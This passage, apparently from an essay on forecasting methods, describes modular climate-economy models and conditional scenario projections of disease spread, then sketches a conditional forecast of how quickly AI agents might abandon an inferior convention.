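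Researchers can also vary a model's structure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds climate-economy models from interchangeable modules for society and the economy, the climate, emission cuts, and climate damage. It treats each combination of modules as a separate possible world and draws that world's uncertain parameters at random. A similar study of lock-in could combine different adjustment rules, networks and institutions, and report the results for each combination separately.

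Finally, researchers can make forecasts that apply only under stated assumptions. Howerton and colleagues distinguish predicting what will happen from projecting what would happen if certain conditions held, as *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* also recommends to health departments. Most rounds of the Hub's projections covered four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake, each with or without a more transmissible variant. Howerton and colleagues could check separately whether the assumptions had held and whether the models were accurate when the assumptions did hold. Unexpected variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 published rounds, and the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average.

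A conditional forecast about lock-in might be that ten AI agents have an even chance of leaving an inferior convention within about 30 years if they revise their choices once a day, independently try the alternative 5% of the time, and keep the same payoffs. Within weeks, researchers could measure how often the agents revise their choices and whether they experiment independently, and withdraw the forecast if either assumption was wrong.
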